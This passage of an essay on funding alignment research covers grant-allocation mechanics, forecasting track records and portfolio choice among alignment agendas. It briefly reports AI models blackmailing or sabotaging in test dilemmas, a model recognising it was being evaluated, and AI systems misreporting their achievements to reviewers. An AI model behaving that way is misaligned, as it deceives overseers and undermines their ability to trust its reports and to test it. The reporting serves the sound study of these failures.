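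The results also depended on who was asked. One statement was that, for the next dollar, work to prevent AI from causing vast suffering is more important than work to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes. The panel leaned towards agreeing (+1.2) and the forum readers towards disagreeing (-1.2). A commenter pointed out that about half the panel worked on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, far more than in the alignment field as a whole, and CaML accepted the point. The forum readers had chosen to take part, so they may not have been representative either.

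### What the next dollar would do

At least one funder of alignment research already turns its advisers' numbers directly into grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in grants, most of them related to AI, to be funded by the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Twelve advisers, called recommenders, assessed the applicants. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing the value of each additional dollar.

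The funder decides how much money each recommender can direct. Zvi (2024) explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* how software then allocates it. The recommenders take turns until the money runs out. On each turn, the software gives $1,000 of a recommender's money to the organisation where that recommender values the next $1,000 most, given what each organisation has already received from other recommenders.

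Suppose two recommenders can each allocate $200,000 among three organisations, in steps of $100,000 to keep the example short. The table shows how much each recommender values the first and second $100,000 that each organisation receives.

| Organisation | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, then 6 | 4, then 2 | 7, then 4 |
| Y | 7, then 5 | 8, then 5 | 7.5, then 5 |
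| Z | 1, then 0 | 9, then 7 | 5, then 3.5 |

Recommender 1 funds X, which is worth 10. Recommender 2 then funds Z, worth 9. Recommender 1 funds Y next, because the first $100,000 for Y is worth 7 and a second $100,000 for X is worth only 6. Recommender 2 would have funded Y next, but a second $100,000 for Y is worth only 5, so Recommender 2 funds Z again. X and Y end up with $100,000 each and Z with $200,000.

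If the software had used the average values for all $400,000, Y would have received $200,000 and X and Z $100,000 each. Taking turns gives more money to Z, which one recommender loves and the other thinks is nearly worthless. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the system deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that all of them like. A funder who uses belief dominance does almost the opposite, starting with the investments that do well under everyone's beliefs.

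Backing enthusiasts makes sense if the best research looks unconvincing to most people at first, but it also rewards overestimates. Suppose a project is really worth 5, and twelve recommenders judge it with independent errors of standard deviation 2. The highest of their judgments will average about 8.3. The fund partly offsets this with a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, but that recommender accounted for only about a tenth of the money in 2025.

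In the 2025 grants, the amount an organisation received varied widely between recommenders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment organisation, received $1,561,000 from a group of three recommenders and $46,000 from a group of six. FAR AI, another research organisation, received $676,000 from the simulated recommender and $243,000 from all the real ones combined. These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because one recommender's grant makes the next dollar less valuable to the others, as Y's first $100,000 did in the example.

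Recommenders can also gain by hiding their enthusiasm. If Recommender 1 understates the value of Y and gives a second $100,000 to X, Recommender 2 will fund Y. The four grants are then worth 24 to Recommender 1 instead of 18. Zvi describes giving less weight to programmes that recruit and train researchers, partly because other recommenders were likely to favour them. This can be a sensible division of labour, but a recommender's curve may then partly reflect a guess about other people's curves.

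### Curves and success probabilities

The curves show how the benefit of funding changes with the amount, which the 2025 survey did not cover. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* notes that they show what each recommender would do with every possible budget. Recommenders don't have to agree on what success would mean for organisations as different as a mathematics group and a policy institute.

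But each point on a curve combines the chance of success, the payoff, the effect of extra money and often a guess about other funders. Recommender 2's value of 9 for the first grant to Z could mean a 90% chance of a benefit worth 10, or a 1% chance of a benefit worth 900. It would be surprising if Z achieved nothing in the first case, but expected in the second. Nobody can measure the recommender's calibration afterwards, because the curve doesn't specify an event or its probability.

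The curves leave out dependence too. Each shows how the value of giving money to one organisation changes with the amount it has received. If X and Y are trying the same method, a grant to X may make funding Y less valuable, but Y's curve will stay the same unless a recommender changes it by hand.

The form of the curve can distort the answers. In earlier rounds, recommenders entered the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would become useless, and how the curve bent in between. Suppose the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line from 10 to zero. If an organisation can use at most $100,000, an extra dollar is worth 1 once it has $90,000. If the recommender accepts its claim that it could use $500,000, an extra dollar at $90,000 is still worth 8.2. Asking for more money therefore made it easier to get the first $100,000. By 2024 the fund had let recommenders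 build curves from several straight pieces, so they could put a high value on the first $100,000 and almost none on the rest.

Recommenders can still enter curves that don't match their views. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical account by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed them after the critic objected. A recommender who may have been that colleague later commented that the figures had made more sense in context, but endorsed the criticism overall.

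The critic also complains that recommenders got too little training and time. The fund had told them to expect 30 hours of work. Its operator replied that they had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 applications. Thirty hours allows 36 minutes for each of those 50, less the time spent skimming the rest. GSK spends about half a day on one drug, after an hour of training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, so a longer elicitation for the largest grants would cost little by comparison.

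The fund does score one group of its advisers. They can make small, fast grants before the main round, and they get more money to give away if the recommenders later value those grants highly. The score depends on the recommenders' opinions, so an adviser could score well without funding a project that succeeds.

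## How well people predict the results of AI research

A few studies have compared people's forecasts with actual results. They cover single AI experiments, the pace of AI progress and the outcomes of grants.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could tell which of two ideas would work better. Each question described a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. Forecasters predicted which method would do better on most of a set of benchmarks (standard tests). The ideas and the answers came from conference papers.

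The team recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, including alignment. The researchers had written 19 papers each on average, and 68% had published on their assigned topic. The majority vote of five researchers was right for 22 of 45 pairs, about the same as chance.

| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
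| AI system trained on earlier pairs | 45 | 64.4% |
| Same AI system, full test | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Same AI system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts judged only 45 pairs, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. The pairs were probably harder than average, because the AI system did worse on them than on the full test. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Some of their errors came from favoring the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

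The 60% for the best experts is not evidence that some of them had skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using the same pairs they scored them on. If five people guessed nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The experts also didn't agree much. Their individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

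The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 that could search for earlier papers and had been trained on 6,000 older pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 answered correctly for about 52% of pairs. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, because the team asked about each pair in both orders and counted an inconsistent answer as wrong.

The system's lead over the experts was seven pairs. Two equally good forecasters with independent errors would differ by at least that much about one time in six, so the evidence that it beats experts is weak. The 77% on the full test is much stronger evidence that it can predict something. But authors mostly publish methods that worked, and a funder also receives proposals for methods that won't. The 33 unpublished ideas were a better test in this respect, but guessing would do at least as well as the system on them about 8% of the time. Each pair also compared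 a new idea with an existing method, so always choosing the more common winner might have scored well.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) is a larger test, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. A small model trained on most of the pairs predicted 77.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The training and test ideas came from the same years, so this part of the study didn't require the model to predict the future. The team reports that the skill also carried over to newer pairs from other fields.

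Even modest accuracy helps to narrow a long list. Suppose a funder puts eight ideas through a knockout contest, in which the best idea has to win three comparisons. The best idea wins the contest 12.5% of the time if each comparison is decided at random, 26% of the time if each is 64% accurate, and 46% of the time if each is 77% accurate.

These systems are less useful for explaining their choices. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, its accuracy fell to 48%. The version of Mule and colleagues' model that gave reasons reached 71.4%, about six points below the version that didn't. Building a portfolio model requires reasons as well as predictions, because an interviewer finds common causes of failure by asking why each project might fail.

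### Ratings before and after the experiment

The unpublished ideas came from a project in which language models and human experts proposed research ideas and other researchers carried them out, spending about 103 hours on each. Reviewers rated the proposals and later the finished work on a ten-point scale. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports how the average ratings changed.

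| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | -1.05 | -0.01 |
| Excitement | -1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | -1.88 | -0.05 |
| Overall | -1.98 | -0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas more effective than the human ones, at 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ones 4.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A funder who had relied on the first ratings would have preferred the AI ideas without getting better results.

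The researchers who carried out the ideas changed about three experimental details per project and left the proposed algorithms alone, so their changes don't explain the fall. According to *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. They were therefore rating the value of success without allowing for the chance of failure. GSK avoids this by asking separately about the value of success and its probability.

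The average effectiveness score for the human ideas hardly changed, but this doesn't show that reviewers could tell which of those ideas would work. The average would also stay the same if they overrated half of the ideas and underrated the other half by the same amount.

### Forecasts of AI progress

People can make very well-calibrated forecasts on some subjects. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events and found that forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points. An hour of training halved the overconfidence over the following year. The most accurate 2% of forecasters in the competition became known as superforecasters.

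Superforecasters have done much worse on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. The table gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

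| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models improved all four scores, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

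The experts may have predicted AI progress better because they were more optimistic about technology, rather than because they understood AI better. They were also more optimistic about climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

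Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no good evidence that the median beat the rule either.

Practice may help researchers more than it helps superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasting contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023. Both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated it.

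The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing panel, LEAP, with over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd (2026), a panel member, compared some of the panel's forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel was less optimistic, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most members also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, and it could do so by April.

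Most forecasters on the panel did correctly expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. Todd chose which questions to discuss, so the comparison is less reliable than a score for every question whose deadline has passed.

LEAP asked its panelists to estimate what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first misreported these shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios, and the institute corrected this after readers objected. A panelist could expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" and still be almost certain that progress would not be rapid.

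Other forecasters came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people surveyed about 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
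| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified, so people who responded afterward had much better information than those who responded before. Even so, the respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026. Respondents came largely through a newsletter about AI progress, whose readers were likely to expect rapid change. The choice of forecasters strongly affected the forecast, as it did for nuclear power.

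Some people did overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes very rapid progress towards superhuman AI, included many numerical predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd also found that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to eighteen months.

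The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. That summer, leading forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving one in 2026, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

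Many of these errors come from the same acceleration in AI, which Todd dates to 2024, so they provide fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. But forecasters in Steinhardt's contests had already underestimated progress before that acceleration, which strengthens the evidence for a general tendency to underestimate it.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research now called Coefficient Giving, make predictions about a grant when they investigate it. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed these predictions across all the causes it funds. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score and 743 had been marked as true or false.

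The predictions were well calibrated overall, though staff were overconfident when they gave chances of 90% or more. Their Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.250 for always answering 50%. Better calibration could hardly have improved the score, since poor calibration added only 0.004 to it. Staff were mainly limited because they couldn't distinguish very well between predictions that would come true and those that wouldn't. About half of the predictions came true. A forecaster could do as well by sorting them into two equal groups, in which 69% and 31% came true, and assigning those probabilities.

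The lead investigators of drug trials were too optimistic, but perfect calibration would have given them a Brier score of about 0.19, better than the 0.213 it would have given Open Philanthropy. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that people running a project may know more about its prospects than the funder does, even if they exaggerate them.

Two features of the record could make the staff look better at predicting than they were. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, sometimes after asking the grantee what had happened. Also, many overdue predictions had not been scored because the grant had not yet come up for renewal. If staff are less likely to revisit grants that went badly, the scored sample will contain too few failures.

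Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and how far ahead staff were predicting. However, about half of the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years or more. Staff also chose their own questions, so they may have made long-range predictions only where they felt able to.

GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and examined 198 that had known results. It considered its score reasonable but concluded that it still had a lot of work to do before the forecasts were really useful.

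### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary news events about as well as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that luck could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from another set of questions.

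A funder would have to choose the AI systems carefully, because a team of all 274 in Wilson's comparison lost by about 12 points. ForecastBench gives AI systems a market price to start from on some questions, but a funder couldn't do the same, because no market sets a price on whether an interpretability project will succeed. *The Copier Line*, a critique of ForecastBench, finds that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI system that copied the price would therefore do well on those questions.

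Portfolio models need conditional forecasts, such as a project's chance of success if a certain assumption is true. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

If that test goes well, AI systems could supply the 1,023 probabilities needed to cover every combination of success and failure among ten projects, far too many to ask an expert for. Alexander points out that the only added cost of asking an AI system about every combination would be computing. Even if nobody trusted its forecasts, the system could also find contradictions in an expert's answers.

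Predicting the effect of a grant is harder than predicting whether a project will succeed if it receives one. Projects that receive $5 million may succeed more often than others partly because funders give more money to promising projects. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this kind of problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can replay the same situation with one thing changed. Funders can't replay a research grant, but they could assign some grants at random among equally good applicants and compare the results.

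Alexander notes that AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress. Adding them to a panel of experts would therefore not remove the main bias in people's forecasts on this subject.

### From experiments to research agendas

These records mostly concern results that arrive within a few years and that anyone can check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and could learn little from them, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge. A forecast such as "Interpretability will make advanced AI safe" would also be too vague.

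Comparing two methods on one benchmark is also much easier than comparing two research agendas. The purpose of a jailbreaking method is to get a model to break its rules as often as possible, so the better of two methods is the one with the higher success rate. Interpretability and debate have no common benchmark, so a forecaster who predicts that one will advance further still has to judge how much each advance would reduce the risk from AI.

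An expert who is well calibrated on individual projects may not be well calibrated on the agenda they belong to. Suppose an agenda contains 20 projects on detecting deception in current models, and an expert correctly predicts that 14 will succeed. The methods will protect people from future models only if those models can't learn to evade them, and the expert's record on the 20 projects would be the same whether or not they can.

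Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the various risks to humanity by 2100. Giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would therefore not have consistently raised or lowered a funder's estimates of the risk. Forecasters may still differ in long-term accuracy, but the tournament can't yet show whether they do.

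The tendency to underestimate AI progress matters for almost any agenda, because a result has to arrive in time to be useful. Suppose three agendas need two, four and six years, and a funder expects AI systems that can evade human control in seven years. All three seem to have enough time. But if those systems arrive in three years, the two slower agendas will be late, even if their researchers forecast their own work perfectly. Faster AI progress could also speed up the research, but probably not equally for every agenda. A funder should therefore ask how long each agenda would take with better AI, as well as how likely it is to succeed.

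## Applying the method to alignment research agendas

A funder dividing money among alignment agendas needs estimates of success probabilities, payoffs and the dependence between the agendas' outcomes, just as an energy department or a drug company does for its research projects. Alignment researchers could supply some of these estimates now, but only for much smaller events than the ones they usually argue about.

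### What would count as success

Experts can't give a useful probability that an agenda will solve alignment, which is what funders would most like to know, because people don't agree on what a solution would be. Carlsmith explained in an earlier essay what it would mean to solve the problem before turning to technical approaches in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). The first of the four steps in Carlsmith's plan, getting an AI system to follow instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue, could at least be tested.

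Describing the odds in words doesn't help much. Anthropic's *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* calls interpretability one of the company's "highest-risk, highest-reward" investments. An expert who gives it a 2% chance of success and one who gives it 40% could both agree with that description.

A milestone is much easier to forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 2027, an automated method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and that the company met the goal in October. This was research on misuse rather than alignment, and Anthropic judged its own result, but anyone who had given the goal a 60% chance could now score that forecast.

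The company's alignment goal ended less clearly. Anthropic had planned to check its training data against Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude models should behave, and to test thoroughly whether its assessments would catch a deliberately misaligned model. It did less of this testing than planned. The data check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. In October, Anthropic retired the goal without calling it met or missed, so a forecast of whether the goal would be met can't be scored.

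### Did the training work?

Researchers can disagree about whether a method worked even after seeing the results. The main dispute in 2026 was about generalisation, meaning whether training a model to behave well in some situations makes it behave well in very different ones. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes an essay in which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment.

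In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail someone or sabotage research, and compared several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
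| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About zero |

The near-copies of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The advice data did better in an audit, even though it looked much less like the test and was a tenth the size of the smaller set of near-copies. But the result depended on details that few forecasters would have thought to ask about. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

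Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the best ones, whereas Lindsey described a common result. But someone who had predicted that "alignment training will generalise" could cite the first account as confirmation, even though the second would make the prediction look wrong.

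Midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later training, has also produced mixed results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well gave better answers to questions like those in the documents, but on average did not behave significantly better in more realistic tests of AI agents. On one benchmark, a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly did better. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) then reported that training on documents discussing a model's own rules of conduct substantially reduced misbehaviour. These results don't contradict each other, because the teams used different documents and OpenAI left out the usual safety training, but they do mean that "midtraining works" is too vague a claim to forecast.

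A perfect test score doesn't settle the question either. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first appeared to be 0% misaligned, but the model had detected that Anthropic was testing it.

Researchers also disagree about how well aligned current models are overall. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most of them pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems sometimes write up their work in a way that convinces reviewers they achieved something they didn't.

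A usable question would have to settle its terms in advance. For example, by the end of 2027, will anyone publish a training method that at least halves a model's misbehaviour in audits that an outside group writes after training ends? The organiser would also have to name the group, specify the model's size and say how the question would be resolved if the model recognises the audits.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) already measure success in roughly this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they score a method by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score it closes. They then test the best methods on a new benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models. They can do this because public benchmarks exist for failures such as deception and flattery. They contrast these failures with problems that are hard to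 supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

### What success would be worth

Milestones make success easier to forecast, but the payoff is still hard to estimate because it depends on what AI developers do with the result. Anthropic's check of its training data worked as planned but added nothing. OpenAI chose to study midtraining partly because developers were more likely to adopt it than changes to the initial training. Developers may also drop a published plan to use a method. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's safety roadmap contains public goals, not commitments. People who train models at the large developers are probably better judges of adoption than the researchers who invent the methods.

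The payoff also depends on which systems developers build. In Field's survey, 27% of AI experts agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce artificial general intelligence. Safety researchers mostly agreed, with an average of 3.57 out of 5, while academics averaged 2.40. An expert who expects a different kind of system to replace language models has reason to put a low value on studying their internals, however likely the research is to succeed.

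The timing of a project may matter even more. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes it as plausible that AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. A three-year project might finish too late, or an AI system might do the same work in a month. Chen and colleagues found that their AI researchers already outperformed 28 experienced people at reducing known alignment failures, although each person had at most eight hours. A grant for that kind of work may add little because the work might get done anyway. The National Research Council's sequestration panel similarly expected companies to do much of the government's research themselves.

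One agenda's value can rise when another fails. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, so methods that inspect the model's internal activity become more valuable.

The difficulty of alignment can also affect an agenda's chance of success and its payoff. Hubinger reproduces a graph by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, that shows different views of how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, an agenda has an 80% chance of success, but success is worth only $10 million because developers would soon have found something similar. If it is hard, the chance is 10% and success is worth $100 million. The expected payoff is $9 million. But a funder who asked for the two averages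 separately would multiply 45% by $55 million and get nearly $25 million. Experts therefore need to estimate the success probability and the payoff under the same conditions.

### Few experts, with a stake in the answer

The people who know an agenda best are few and closely connected. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on taking neural networks apart to see how they work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives 30 to 60 for a neighbouring line of interpretability research, and at least one researcher, Lee Sharkey, is listed under both. The encouraging papers by Kutasov and colleagues and Li and colleagues share three authors, so a funder shouldn't count them as two independent opinions.

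As with the energy forecasts, adding more experts would not remove errors they all share. Many alignment researchers also have little experience of how agendas turn out. Only about 40% of the researchers who answered Berg and colleagues' 2024 survey had been in the field for two years or more.

Researchers can also change direction together. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to problems with more immediate uses. Lindsey reports a similar move at Anthropic, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both teams may have responded sensibly to the same evidence, or one may have influenced the other. Either way, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be.

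The experts also have an interest in the result, since they or their colleagues could lose a grant if the probability is low. Outside forecasters don't have this conflict of interest, but they know less about the research, and superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress.

### Three agendas and money for two

A hypothetical funder can afford two of three agendas and wants at least one to reach its milestone. Agendas A and B are two ways of training good values into a model. Both depend on the same assumption, for instance that such training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Each has a 60% chance of success if the assumption holds and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Agenda C monitors models for bad behaviour and has a 20% chance either way.

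If the assumption has a 40% chance of holding, A and B each have an overall chance of

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27.

Treating them as independent gives a 47% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 42% for A and C, so the funder would choose A and B. But the two tend to fail together. The correct figure for A and B is

0.4 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.39,

and the funder should choose A and C.

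| Chance that the assumption holds | A and B, treated as independent | A and B, correct figure | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 47% | 39% | 42% |
| 60% | 62% | 54% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 69% | 59% |

The best choice switches to A and B when the probability that the assumption is true passes about 47%. Two experts who put that probability at 40% and 60% but agree on everything else would therefore divide the money differently. A funder who ignored the dependence would switch too early, at 27%.

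*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026), a mathematical model by two economists, offers a good reason for such a disagreement. In the model, a trainer corrects an agent's behaviour in some situations, and the agent adjusts its underlying bias, which affects what it does elsewhere. The value of this generalisation depends on which biases the trainer considers possible. If any bias is possible, generalisation has no value to the trainer, who should choose the training situations as if generalisation didn't occur. Two researchers could therefore see the same experiment and disagree about the assumption because they have different ideas of what might be wrong with the AI model.

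Investigating the assumption may be better than arguing about it. If funders could find out whether it was true before choosing, they would back A and B if it held, for an 84% chance of success, and A and C if it didn't, for 24%. With a 40% chance that it holds, the overall chance of success is 48%, which is 6 percentage points higher than the best choice without that knowledge. Choosing the wrong pair lowers the chance of success by only 2 points. Real experiments would settle the question less completely, and would take time and money, but the comparison suggests that the portfolio should include them.

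### Reasons to try

Funders already make these judgments without writing them down. Someone who backs A and B is acting as if the assumption had at least a 47% chance of being true, perhaps without having thought about it. With explicit numbers, two advisers who seem to disagree about B can discover that their disagreement is about the assumption, then look for evidence on it.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that without an explicit ranking, funders may simply follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, and neglect less publicised work that might achieve more. This is a good reason to ask a wide range of people, because estimates from experts who come mainly from those same laboratories may only reproduce the existing priorities.

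Explicit probabilities can also be checked against results. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in its jailbreak goal, and no result could have shown that to be too high or too low. Suppose instead that experts gave each of 20 independent milestones a 70% chance of success. If they were right, ten or fewer would succeed only about 5% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of overconfidence. The test would not be very sensitive, however, because if each milestone really had a 50% chance, more than ten would still succeed about 41% of the time.

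### Reasons not to

A portfolio model produces a ranking even when its inputs are bad. In the example, A and B become the better choice if C's chance of success falls from 20% to below 17%, and nobody can judge a research agenda that precisely. But an error that small barely lowers the funder's chance of success. If C's chance were 15%, a funder who chose A and C would have a 38% chance of success, compared with 39% for A and B.

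Large errors are a more serious problem. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have no basis for predicting it, and this may well apply to whether an agenda will make much more capable systems safe. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, and neither can point to a relevant track record, an average of about 25% gives a false impression of knowledge. The funder would do better to publish both answers and leave the question out of the calculation.

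Asking about milestones also favours research that produces measurable results quickly. O'Brien and colleagues list eight areas that experts considered very important but unlikely to advance much with $10 million over two years, including secure computing hardware and methods for getting models to reveal what they know. A model that counted only two-year milestones would give these areas almost no funding, and could also miss basic research whose uses nobody can yet describe. A funder could reserve a fixed share of the budget for such work, but the model would not show how large that share should be.

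Herding would also be a risk. Once a funder publishes estimates, researchers may repeat them or move to the agendas with the highest ones, which would make the next round of experts agree even more. Collecting the first answers privately helps, but experts who have read the same papers and worked in the same offices still won't be independent.

Experts could also exaggerate on purpose. Suppose four experts give the assumption chances of 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The average is 42.5%, so the funder chooses A and C. If the last expert works on B and says 90%, the average rises to 47.5% and B gets the grant instead of C. Calculated with the honest average, this switch lowers the chance of at least one success by only about 1.4 percentage points, but C's researchers lose their funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders can similarly gain from hiding their enthusiasm. Scoring discourages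 such behaviour only if experts care more about their scores than about the grant, so people with a grant at stake shouldn't set the numbers that decide it.

### A small trial

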